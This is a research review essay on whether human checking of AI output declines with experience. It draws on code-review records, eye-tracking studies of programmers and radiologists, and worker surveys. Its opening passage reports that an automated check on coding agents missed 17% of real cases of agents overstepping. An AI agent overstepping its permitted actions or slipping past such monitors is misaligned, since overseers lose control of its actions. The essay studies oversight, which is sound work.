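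Anthropic's own engineers give the strongest reason for caution. In their earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of the 52 real examples of overstepping. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The engineers concede that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, which protects careless users better than they would protect themselves, but it may still protect careful users less well than their own reviews do.

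Bodkin and colleagues, who work outside the company, make a broader criticism. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a way of working in which people manage agents only by exception. Bodkin and colleagues argue that what he describes includes no check that anyone understands what the agents produce, and that approval without understanding is meaningless. They want independent auditors to pick pieces of work and have the people responsible explain them without AI help. If those people couldn't explain a piece of work, its development would stop. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify them. The objection applies to permission prompts as well, since a person can approve every command without understanding the resulting code.

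The new default also makes it harder to compare new and experienced users in future. New users now start with a setting similar to the one experienced users previously chose, so a low rate of manual approval is no longer evidence of experience, trust or fatigue.

### Reviewing the finished code

If experienced users have moved their checking from individual actions to the finished change, their code review should not have declined, but some insiders suggest it has. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Pull request records provide broader evidence, but it is mixed.

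*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written pull requests merged without review in open-source projects fell over time, and that in the typical project it was always close to zero. Projects that skipped reviews seemed to decide based on risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate varied only from 8% to 14% across types of change.

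Review time is a poor guide to review quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agent-written pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, yet those from four of the five agents received more comments. The agents' pull requests may have merged faster because their tasks were simple. Another open-source study, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), found that maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request, and 10% more pull requests, after their projects adopted an automated reviewer. The automated reviewer may have created some of this extra work.

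Bodkin and colleagues report a decline in a different measure, the number of human review comments per line of code. In leading open-source AI projects, this rate fell while the amount of code grew, and it was far lower for code from automated accounts. But the rate can fall simply because changes get longer. If a typical change grows from 35 to 61 lines and reviewers write the same number of comments on it, the rate drops by 43%.

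Those sizes come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

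| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with human comments nearly halved, but by these figures people still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

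The check rate clearly fell, but workload and company policy can explain much of the drop. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through automated review and approval, so reviewers did not choose to skip those changes.

The fall did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and the merge rate slipped only from 91% to 85%. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence because less demanding reviewers would also keep it high.

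Reviewers did not check AI-written code less carefully than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. They were no less likely to get a human review. If reviewers had come to trust AI code by habit, it should have received fewer comments and merged sooner after the first review. The comparison can't rule out that reviewers became less careful with all code equally, and the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

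The evidence closest to the claim compares the same developers' reviews before and after the month each started using AI. Afterwards, they reviewed more, but their approvals without comment rose faster than their reviews with comments. Across the company, the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. This doesn't prove that reviewers looked less closely, since they can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But if they did read each change less closely, the most likely cause is that they had the same amount of attention for twice as many changes, which could happen as easily in someone's first month with AI as in their tenth.

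## Eye-tracking and viewing-time studies

Eye trackers can show how much of the code a reviewer read before approving a pull request without comment. Most are cameras mounted near the screen that record where a person's eyes point, 60 times a second in many studies and 1,000 times a second in some. Researchers have used them on programmers, radiologists and dentists working with AI. Nearly all of these studies compare people working with and without AI, or with and without an AI label, over one or two sessions, so they show a good deal about how AI changes where people look but very little about how this changes as people gain experience with a tool.

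### What gaze can and can't show

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). Researchers choose how long a rest must last to count as a fixation. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum of 200 milliseconds, while *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024) uses 60, so the two studies' fixation counts can't be compared.

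An area of interest is a part of the screen that researchers analyse separately, such as a function in a program or a tumour on a scan. Dwell time is the total time a person spends looking at it. With images, researchers also calculate coverage, the share of the image close to where the person looked.

A person who spends less time looking at AI suggestions may have become more skilled or less careful. Suppose a reviewer reads 40-line code changes written by AI, and ten lines in each handle payments and could do serious damage. The numbers below are hypothetical.

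| Seconds spent looking at | Month 1 | Month 6, selective reviewer | Month 6, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 routine lines | 90 | 25 | 45 |
| 10 payment lines | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| Whole change | 120 | 60 | 60 |

Total viewing time halves in both versions of month 6. The selective reviewer now spends slightly longer on the dangerous lines, but this is visible only when viewing time is measured separately for each area of interest. To make this comparison, researchers need to decide beforehand which lines matter, as Manzey and colleagues did when they worked out which readings their students needed to open.

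Domain experts also spend less time looking. Castner and colleagues review research in which experts find an abnormality in a medical image sooner than novices do and spend more of their fixations on the relevant parts. Obvious abnormalities need fewer fixations than subtle ones. In code review, however, Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked at faulty code longer found more of the bugs.

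A long look doesn't guarantee a good check either. A confused person may stare at a line for a long time, and several of Manzey's students opened the right readings without taking them in. People can also check something other than the code. In an experiment by Bertram and colleagues, which Khojah and colleagues describe, reviewers who believed that a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests. If the area of interest had covered only the code, this would have looked like less checking, though reading the tests may be a good way to find a fault.

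### Reading code that an AI wrote

In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) reported an early result that looked like complacency. Twenty-one students worked on a Minesweeper game for 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner. With the partner, they typed for half the time and watched and commented for the other half. The 15 students with usable eye-tracking data looked at each token (a single element of code, such as a variable name) for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, compared with 696 when they typed beside a partner and 664 when they watched one. With Copilot, they also made fewer fixations per token, and the first fixation was slightly shorter.

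Al Madi saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection, and warns programmers about complacency. That may be the right explanation, but the students also seem to have produced more code with Copilot, averaging 19 logical lines, compared with 11 when typing beside a partner and 15 when watching one for the same amount of time. Spreading the same reading time over more code leaves less time for each token. People who type their own code also look at it while deciding what to write next, which isn't checking. Because the students looked at different code in each condition, the study can't show whether they missed more errors with Copilot.

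Researchers can avoid the last problem by showing everyone the same code and changing only what they say about it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects containing 12 bugs that Copilot had produced. They told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 people they didn't tell, 11 never realised it.

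The informed group averaged 254 seconds of fixation time per task and fixed 58% of the bugs, compared with 207 seconds and 45% for the others. However, the groups were small, and both differences were near the usual threshold for statistical significance. The informed participants also seemed to use Copilot more while fixing the bugs, which might have helped them as much as the extra reading did.

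Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 software professionals from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, to review four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, apart from any faults the researchers added, but some segments were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Each segment had this label for some participants and no label for others, so differences in the code itself couldn't explain the result.

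The participants fixated on labelled code for longer, and the difference grew with the code's complexity. The label made almost no difference on simple code. It added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on one six-line segment, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex segment of 25 lines. Khojah and colleagues also use the length of saccades, the eye's jumps between fixations, as a measure of thoroughness, since reviewers who skim make longer jumps than those who go line by line. In most segments, the label changed the average jump, which was about 85 to 110 pixels, by only two or three pixels.

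Khojah and colleagues conclude that the reviewers spent more time but were no more thorough. The data don't fully support the second claim. Unchanged saccade lengths are good evidence that reviewers skipped about as much as before, but they don't rule out rereading. Someone who reads the same ten lines twice makes eye jumps of the same length as someone who reads them once, and the second reading may well catch something. The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but deliberately did not assess whether participants found them, so it isn't known whether the extra time helped.

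Besides naming the supposed author, the label highlighted the code and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched. Unlabelled code had no prompt. Some of the extra time may therefore come from the highlighting and the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI.

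| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Gaze result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Madi | 15 students with usable gaze data | Writing a game | Copilot or a human partner | 12–16% less time per token with Copilot |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 people, mostly students | Finding and fixing bugs | Same code, told or not told that Copilot wrote it | 23% more fixation time when told |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | Reviewing finished files | Same code, with or without an AI label | Up to 60% more fixation time with the label, same saccade length |

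These results can all be true because the participants had different tasks and the studies made different comparisons. Al Madi's students wanted a working game, and reading each suggestion closely would have slowed them down. The professionals only had to review code. The same programmer might skim Copilot's suggestions while writing code but read a colleague's AI-labelled pull request with extra care. Knowing that an AI wrote some code can also make people read it for longer than they otherwise would, even if they still give it less attention than code they wrote with a partner.

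The practitioners' behaviour is mild evidence against the claim that people scrutinise AI output less the more they use it. By 2026, many of them had probably used AI coding tools for some time. If that had taught them to accept AI code with little checking, they should have spent less time looking at code labelled as AI-generated. He and colleagues' company records are consistent with this, since reviewers wrote slightly more comments on AI-labelled changes than on comparable ones. Neither the records nor the experiment would reveal a decline that affected all code equally, and Khojah and colleagues do not break their results down by how long each person had used AI.

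The effect of a label may also depend on its rarity. In the experiment, half of the files had no label, and the rest had one or two labeled segments each. In a company like He's, which attributed 90% of its pull requests to AI, reviewers can no longer use a label to decide where to spend extra time.

Other physical signals are harder to interpret than gaze. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity, eye movements, heart rate and sweating while students in Bari and Copenhagen programmed with and without AI. With AI, a measure of brain activity was lower in the first task, and the students blinked more in the second. Burelli and colleagues take both as signs of reduced mental engagement. But students with less code to write could be less engaged overall and still check the AI's code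 properly. The pattern was the same for undergraduates and graduate students, so the study provides no evidence that seniority reduces the effect.

### AI marks on medical images

When software marks suspicious areas on a scan, radiologists may study the marks and neglect the rest of the image, where the software may have missed a tumour.

In mammography, AI support seems to narrow somewhat where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 breast-screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without an AI system. With AI, they fixated on the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, while the share of the breast close to a fixation fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. Reading time stayed at about 30 seconds.

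The radiologists also became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. The chance that a reader would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case rose from 93% to 97%. Gommers and colleagues therefore describe the narrower search as more efficient. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they also acknowledge that steering radiologists' eyes towards suspicious areas may raise concerns about automation bias.

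Their average can't settle that concern. Looking less at the rest of the breast does no harm when the AI has marked the right place, so the important test is how well readers find cancers the AI leaves unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose their images to include many of these. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

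Gaze changed much less. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. These rates cover the whole reading, so they don't show whether readers looked at the tumour and dismissed it or searched too narrowly to see it.

Another of Taib's results complicates the explanation. In the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% in the first round to 39% in the second. If they had simply followed the AI, they should have raised more false alarms. Perhaps they had become more reluctant to report anything, which would reduce both false alarms and detections. Every reader worked without AI first, so the study can't separate an effect of AI from a general change between rounds. The study is still the most worrying of the gaze studies, because experienced professionals missed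 cancers that they could otherwise find.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that marks had the opposite effect on how radiologists searched chest X-rays. In this pilot study, three radiologists read 180 images with boxes drawn around suspected lesions, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate an AI that is right 80% of the time. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered an extra 10.5 percentage points of the lungs, so they seem to have used some of the extra time to search elsewhere.

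The order of the sessions may explain part of this. All three radiologists used the boxes first, so when they read without them they had already practised the task and seen every image, and might have been quicker even if the boxes had no effect.

One of the three radiologists' results show how misleading viewing time can be. Without boxes, the radiologist with five years' experience was the fastest, at a median of 4.4 seconds per image, yet found 79% of the lesions, more than either colleague, and raised the most false alarms. With boxes, the same radiologist appeared to work more carefully, taking slightly longer and covering more of the lungs, but correctly judged only two of the 12 images that contained a lesion and no box, compared with eight in the session without boxes. The other two radiologists did slightly better on these images in the session with boxes.

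The viewing times come only from images with correct boxes, so this radiologist may have looked less carefully at images without one. A sample of one person and 12 images is also weak evidence about radiologists in general. But a hospital that monitored only reading time and coverage on the correctly marked images would have seen a small improvement and missed a large increase in over-reliance.

Castner and colleagues had 22 dentists in Berlin each examine 20 X-rays for tooth decay. For half of the images, the dentists could switch the AI's marks on and off. On average, they first switched the marks on 44% of the way through viewing an image and kept them on for about a quarter of the viewing time. The researchers think the dentists mostly formed their own view first and then used the AI as a second opinion.

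When AI was available, the dentists spent 5.5 seconds looking at menus, lists and other parts of the interface, compared with 2.3 seconds without it. They did not look at the X-ray itself any less, spending 54 seconds on it with AI and 49 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This analysis did not examine where on the teeth they looked, so it can't show whether they neglected the ones the AI hadn't marked.

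The evidence so far suggests that AI marks can, but don't always, draw attention away from the rest of an image. This may depend on whether readers take extra time. Gommers's radiologists spent about as long on each mammogram as before, so more attention to one area was likely to mean less elsewhere. Matsumoto's radiologists took longer and looked more widely. Most of the dentists chose to search before seeing the marks. This might preserve their usual search, but the dental study didn't compare it with showing the marks from the start.

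AI can also make reading much faster without an obvious loss of accuracy. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening* (2022), a study of Chinese patients, the median reading time was 215 seconds per mammogram without AI and 106 seconds with it. Readers with AI detected more of the cancers and were not significantly worse at clearing healthy patients, so the shorter reading times probably weren't a sign of neglect. Test sets like Gommers's contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the low-prevalence effect could make detection rates lower in practice.

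### Tracking gaze for longer

Taib's readers and Matsumoto's radiologists had several weeks between sessions, but only so that they would forget the images. They didn't use the AI in the meantime, and each group read with it in only one of its two sessions. The dental study gives some evidence of change within a session. The dentists took noticeably longer with AI on the first few images, and a fluctuating difference remained through the rest of the 20, but ten images with AI are too few to form a habit.

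Burelli and colleagues mention one study with repeated sessions, in which Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity while people worked with a language model. Brain regions were less strongly connected than during unassisted work, and the effect built up over the sessions. The repeated sessions bring this study closer to the claim, which is about change over time, but it didn't measure whether anyone checked the model's output.

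Driving studies offer a closer parallel. Partly automated cars can steer and keep their distance, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) followed 20 volunteers for a month as they drove such cars or cars with only adaptive cruise control. After a month with the partly automated system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as at the start. Unlike most studies of professional AI use, this one followed the same people over time. But a driver has to watch continuously and may have seconds to react, while a lawyer or programmer can check finished work at any time. Drivers also see most of the system's mistakes immediately. The volunteers weren't professionals, and the signs of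 disengagement don't show how many dangerous situations they would have missed.

Gaze studies of AI users are so short partly because eye tracking has practical problems that few companies would accept at every desk for six months. Al Madi's students kept their heads on a chin rest. Tang and colleagues recalibrated their tracker before every task, because its measurements drift. Castner and colleagues discarded 80 of 440 recordings for poor signal quality.

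A webcam would be easier to use than a dedicated eye tracker. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. The prototype also records the text on the screen, and a companion tool records conversations with AI assistants. Webcam estimates may be too rough to show whether a developer read a particular variable name, but they might be enough to show whether the developer looked at a function before approving it.

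A company could collect such data from consenting developers for six months and plant occasional errors, as in the test proposed earlier for code completions. If developers looked at less code but still caught the planted errors, they would have learned where to look. If they looked less at the faulty lines and caught fewer errors, that would support the claim. If they looked as much as before but caught fewer errors, gaze data alone would not reveal the problem.

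People who know their eyes are being recorded may read with unusual care in the first weeks and relax as they get used to the camera. Their viewing time would then fall even if their attitude to AI had not changed. Recording how the same developers read human-written code would help tell the two effects apart. Getting used to the camera should affect how long they view both kinds of code, while growing trust in AI should mainly reduce the time they spend reading AI-written code.

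## Surveys of workers who use AI

Researchers can survey thousands of people about the AI they use in their own jobs, whereas the eye-tracking studies each had a few dozen participants at most. But surveys rely on what workers report, and people don't always know or admit how carefully they read. In most surveys, each person also answers only once, so the results can show that workers who are confident in an AI check it less than workers who aren't, but not whether anyone checks less than they did a year ago.

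### Confidence and critical thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used ChatGPT or similar tools at work at least once a week. Each person described three real tasks, if possible one where the AI had created something, one where it had supplied information and one where it had given advice. Removing vague and duplicate answers left 936 examples. For each example, workers said whether they had done any critical thinking and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

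The workers reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or about 59%. Lee and colleagues define critical thinking broadly, including setting a goal before opening the tool, rewording a prompt and adjusting the tone of an email, so this figure does not show how often workers checked the AI's output. When the workers explained what they had done, 114 of the 319 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 mentioned looking up sources that the AI had cited. The workers chose which tasks to describe, and may have remembered the ones that took some thought. Before answering, they had read examples of critical thinking with AI, such as verifying a piece of code, which made the question clearer but may also have suggested that reporting critical thinking was the better answer.

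Lee and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" change with each factor while the other factors stay the same. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Raising e to the power of a factor's coefficient gives the odds ratio, the number by which the odds are multiplied.

| Factor | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, per point | −0.69 | 0.50 |
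| Confidence in one's own ability, per point | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the output, per point | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Tendency to reflect on one's work, per standard deviation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| General trust in generative AI, per standard deviation | −0.01 | 0.99 |

Each extra point of confidence in the AI thus halves the odds of critical thinking. If a worker has a 59% chance of thinking critically about a task (odds of 1.44), one more point lowers the chance to 42% (odds of 0.72), and a second point lowers it to 27%. One more point on both of the other confidence scales would multiply the odds by about 1.8, not quite enough to cancel one more point of confidence in the AI.

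General trust in AI, the last factor in the table, was the only one that made no detectable difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that workers' confidence in the AI for a particular task may already capture any effect of general trust. If so, workers decide how much to check for each task, and someone enthusiastic about AI may still read a legal summary closely. That would be sensible if their confidence matched the AI's reliability at each task, but the survey data can't show whether it did, because there was no independent record of which outputs were right.

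The survey also doesn't establish that confidence makes people think less critically, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Checking less could instead keep workers confident, because they would find fewer errors. Easy tasks could also produce both high confidence and little checking.

The larger problem for the claim about experienced users is that the model doesn't include how long people have used the tool. The survey is evidence that checking declines over months only if confidence in the AI grows with use, and if a rise in one person's confidence has the same effect as a difference in confidence between two people or two tasks. The first assumption is plausible for some users, but others will encounter errors and lose confidence.

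In 55% of the examples where the question applied, workers said that evaluating and quality-checking took less effort with AI than without it, and in 16% they said it took more. Media summaries can easily misreport such findings as a decline in checking, but the workers were comparing AI with no AI, not one year with another. Less effort can also mean that the AI made the same checks easier. Lee and colleagues noticed that some workers confused an easier task with less critical thinking, often when they were happy with the output.

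### The reasons workers give

The workers also explained in their own words why they had not thought critically about some tasks. Most of their reasons match a term in the earlier cost-benefit rule: the expected error rate (p), the chance that a check finds an error (d), the loss from a missed error (L) or the time a check takes (c).

| Reason | Workers who gave it (of 319) | Term in the rule |
|---|---|---|
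| They trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 | Low p |
| They had trouble inspecting the answer, for instance because they didn't know the subject | 58 | Low d |
| The task was trivial | 55 | Low L |
| They lacked time | 44 | High c |
| The output was secondary to their main goal | 14 | Low L |
| Checking wasn't part of their job | 11 | Low L for them |

Another 72 workers said they struggled to improve an answer even when they could see its limits, which is a difficulty in fixing errors rather than finding them.

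Some of these reasons for not checking are better than others. One worker used AI pictures only as a visual reference, so mistakes in them hardly mattered. A sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and said this left little time to think about the results. The time pressure was real, but it didn't make the AI's errors less harmful to customers. A marketing writer left verification to others on the team, which works only if they don't assume the writer has already checked.

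The 58 workers who couldn't inspect an answer may have wanted to check it, but more time or a stronger warning would not have helped them. This is consistent with the regression, in which people who felt able to evaluate the output reported more critical thinking.

Some workers believed they could rely on the tool because it had worked well for them before. One said that ChatGPT "usually gives good answers" to simple factual questions. This is the closest the survey comes to describing an effect of experience, and these workers seem to have lowered their estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Others believed that AI output was always truthful, which they could not have learned from careful experience.

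The table mostly shows workers skipping checks by calculation, but it may undercount habit. The researchers asked for reasons, and people can usually think of one afterwards. Habits are also hard to report because they involve no decision to remember. One worker came close to describing a habit. The AI only had to make a passage sound professional, and the worker knew it could, so "I just never thought about it".

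Fear of bad consequences was the most common reason for thinking critically, with 116 mentions. One pharmacist double-checked documents for a professional review because an error might have led to suspension. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people likewise accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake.

### Does trust reduce checking?

In *Verification Without Distrust*, published in July 2026, Pyae tested the common assumption that people who trust chatbots more check them less. Participants, about two-thirds of whom used a chatbot daily, rated how far they agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". Pyae found no detectable link between the two ratings.

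Some participants described both trusting the AI and checking its work. One usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but still checked every response. Pyae compares this to proofreading, which careful writers do whether or not they expect to find a mistake. If many professionals work this way, their trust in an AI could grow for months without them checking it less.

A weak link between trust and checking could still exist, because single questions are imprecise measures, which pulls correlations towards zero. If 60% of the variation in each answer reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as −0.15, the lower end of Pyae's confidence interval. Without the five people who gave identical answers throughout, the interval extended to −0.28, which would correspond to a true correlation of −0.47 under the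 same assumption.

The result also agrees with Lee's survey better than it first seems to, because Lee and colleagues found no effect of general trust either. They found an effect only of confidence in the AI for a given task, which Pyae did not ask about. Pyae acknowledges that asking about particular kinds of content might reveal links that a general question misses. More participants said they always verify facts than said they always verify numbers (51.6%) or work-related output (47.7%). The work-related figure is hard to apply to professionals, because 69.9% of the sample were students and some of them may have had no job.

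In Pyae's survey, people who often asked the chatbot to rephrase or improve its answers were considerably more satisfied with it (correlation 0.48), while people who double-checked were only slightly more satisfied (0.21). Asking for a better answer often produces one, whereas a check usually leaves the user with the same answer. If habits depend on rewards, checking is the less likely of the two to last. The survey can't show whether checking fades, because each person answered it only once and it did not compare new users with long-standing ones.

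### Surveys that include time

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who do "vibe coding" and asked how long they had been using AI. Vibe coding means describing software to an AI in ordinary language and judging the result mainly by running it. A third of the respondents were professional developers, a third were novices and a third had no programming background.

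About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. A similar share of the novices said they often do, and the non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never check. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed with the statement "I run AI-generated code without checking it first", or in whether they said they test or review the code carefully.

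All three groups also described the code as useful but often flawed. The non-developers were more likely to say they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the code. They seem to expect errors about as often as professionals do, but have less chance of finding them.

In a further analysis, Fawzy and colleagues included how long each person had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how much they coded without it. Professional status then no longer predicted checking, but people who did more coding of their own checked AI code more often. The researchers do not list how long a person had been vibe coding as a significant predictor of checking, although people who had done it for longer were less likely to respond to an error by simply prompting the AI again.

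This is some evidence against the claim. If months of use led people to stop checking, the longest-standing users should have reported checking less, and half of the professionals had been vibe coding for more than a year. But a sample of 162 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect. People who had problems with unchecked code may also have given up vibe coding before the survey, so the remaining long-standing users would be those for whom it worked well. And vibe coders by definition rely on running the code, so they may have read little of it closely to begin with.

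The result for independent coding suggests that checking could decline more slowly, through loss of practice. If writing code themselves keeps professionals checking, and they write less as they hand more of it to AI, they may check less even though how long they have used the tool has no direct effect. But people who like to understand code may both write more of it and check more, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

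Fawzy and colleagues also provide an unusual test of how reliable such answers are. They asked people to classify their programming experience in January 2026 and again about four weeks later. Of the 96 people whose answers they could match, 25 put themselves in a different group the second time, though few of them can have changed that much in a month. Answers about how often people check AI output are probably at least as unstable, because that is harder to judge than whether one is a professional developer.

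The three-wave study by Hümmer and colleagues, published in January 2026, covers six months but can't track individuals because people dropped out and joined between waves. The researchers also ran no statistical tests.

In the third wave, nine participants (39.1%) said they think about a problem first, then search the internet, ask ChatGPT and process the result further, up from three (14.3%) in the first wave. This routine starts with the person's own thinking, so the change doesn't look like growing passivity. "Further processing" could include checking the answer or just pasting it into a document.

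Each wave also included four math problems of increasing difficulty. People who used ChatGPT on a problem said whether they believed the answer was correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were right, but 82.4% of people believed their answer was right and 68.6% thought they could prove it. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in working with AI has become verifying answers rather than producing them.

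These figures are weak support for that claim, though it may be true. Only people who had used ChatGPT answered the questions about belief and proof, while the accuracy figure seems to include everyone who submitted an answer. The researchers report that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and then 47.8%. The first two percentages match 20 and 17 people out of 21, the size of the first wave, and the last matches 11 out of 23, the size of the third. The decline may therefore combine answers from different waves. Even if the overconfidence is real, it shows how people judged difficult problems, not whether they checked less as the months passed.

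### What the opinion polls ask

Opinion polls have many more respondents, but they usually include only one or two questions about checking. Companies that sell something related to the result often pay for these polls.

In October 2026, TechRadar's "This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem" reported that 24% of 2,000 British workers verify an AI-generated answer before proceeding. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for O'Reilly, a company that sells workplace training, and O'Reilly's spokeswoman recommended more training. TechRadar does not give the exact question, so the 24% could be people who always verify or people who picked verification from a list of possible next steps.

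The largest study comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. The university team says it worked independently. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. In Australia the figure was 57%, according to the university and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025). The snapshot words the item as having "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", so a worker who had done this once could truthfully say yes.

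In the *AI Oversight Gap*, a survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, 40% of workers said they review AI output every time and 25% said they do so most of the time. The other 35% said they review it rarely or only occasionally, and about half of these do so only when something seems off. The poll covered over 1,000 employed Americans, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026).

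Other polls seem to show workers checking almost all AI output. Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators, polled over 400 American engineering professionals and students. Nearly nine in ten verify AI outputs before relying on them, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* describes a British study of 1,000 business decision-makers, 99% of whom spend some time each week checking AI output.

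| Poll | Reported by | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly | TechRadar | Workers who verify an AI answer before proceeding | 24% |
| Resume Now | Resume Now | Workers who review AI output every time | 40% |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who have relied on AI output without evaluating it | About 67% |
| Omni Calculator | Allwork.Space | Engineers and students who verify before relying on outputs | Nearly 90% |
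| British decision-makers | Onrec | People who spend any time checking in a week | 99% |

In a poll of 1,000 Americans who use AI at work by the company Connext Global, described in HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*, 17% said AI can run with minimal human involvement, while 70% thought reliable AI needs a person to review or oversee it. People who think review is necessary may still skip it when they are busy.

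### Why the shares differ so widely

Much of the spread can come from wording alone. Take 100 hypothetical workers who each receive the same number of AI outputs. Twenty check every output, 50 check half, 20 check one in ten, and ten check none. A pollster could report any of these results:

| What the pollster counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers who check every output | 20% |
| Workers who check at least half of their outputs | 70% |
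| Workers who ever check | 90% |
| Workers who have used an output without checking it | 80% |
| Outputs that somebody checked | 47% |

Readers could conclude from the first result that hardly anyone checks AI, and from the third that nearly everyone does. Only the last measure is a check rate, and none of the polls measured it.

Some of the real polls agree fairly well when their results are expressed as the share of people who don't always check AI output. If 40% of Resume Now's respondents review it every time, that share is 60%. It is about 55% among Fawzy's professional developers, and about two-thirds of the employees in the Melbourne study have relied on output without evaluating it. If O'Reilly's 24% are the people who always verify, the share there is 76%. These surveys covered different people and tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck. But it seems likely that more than half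 of workers who use AI don't always check its output, and that a large minority say they always do.

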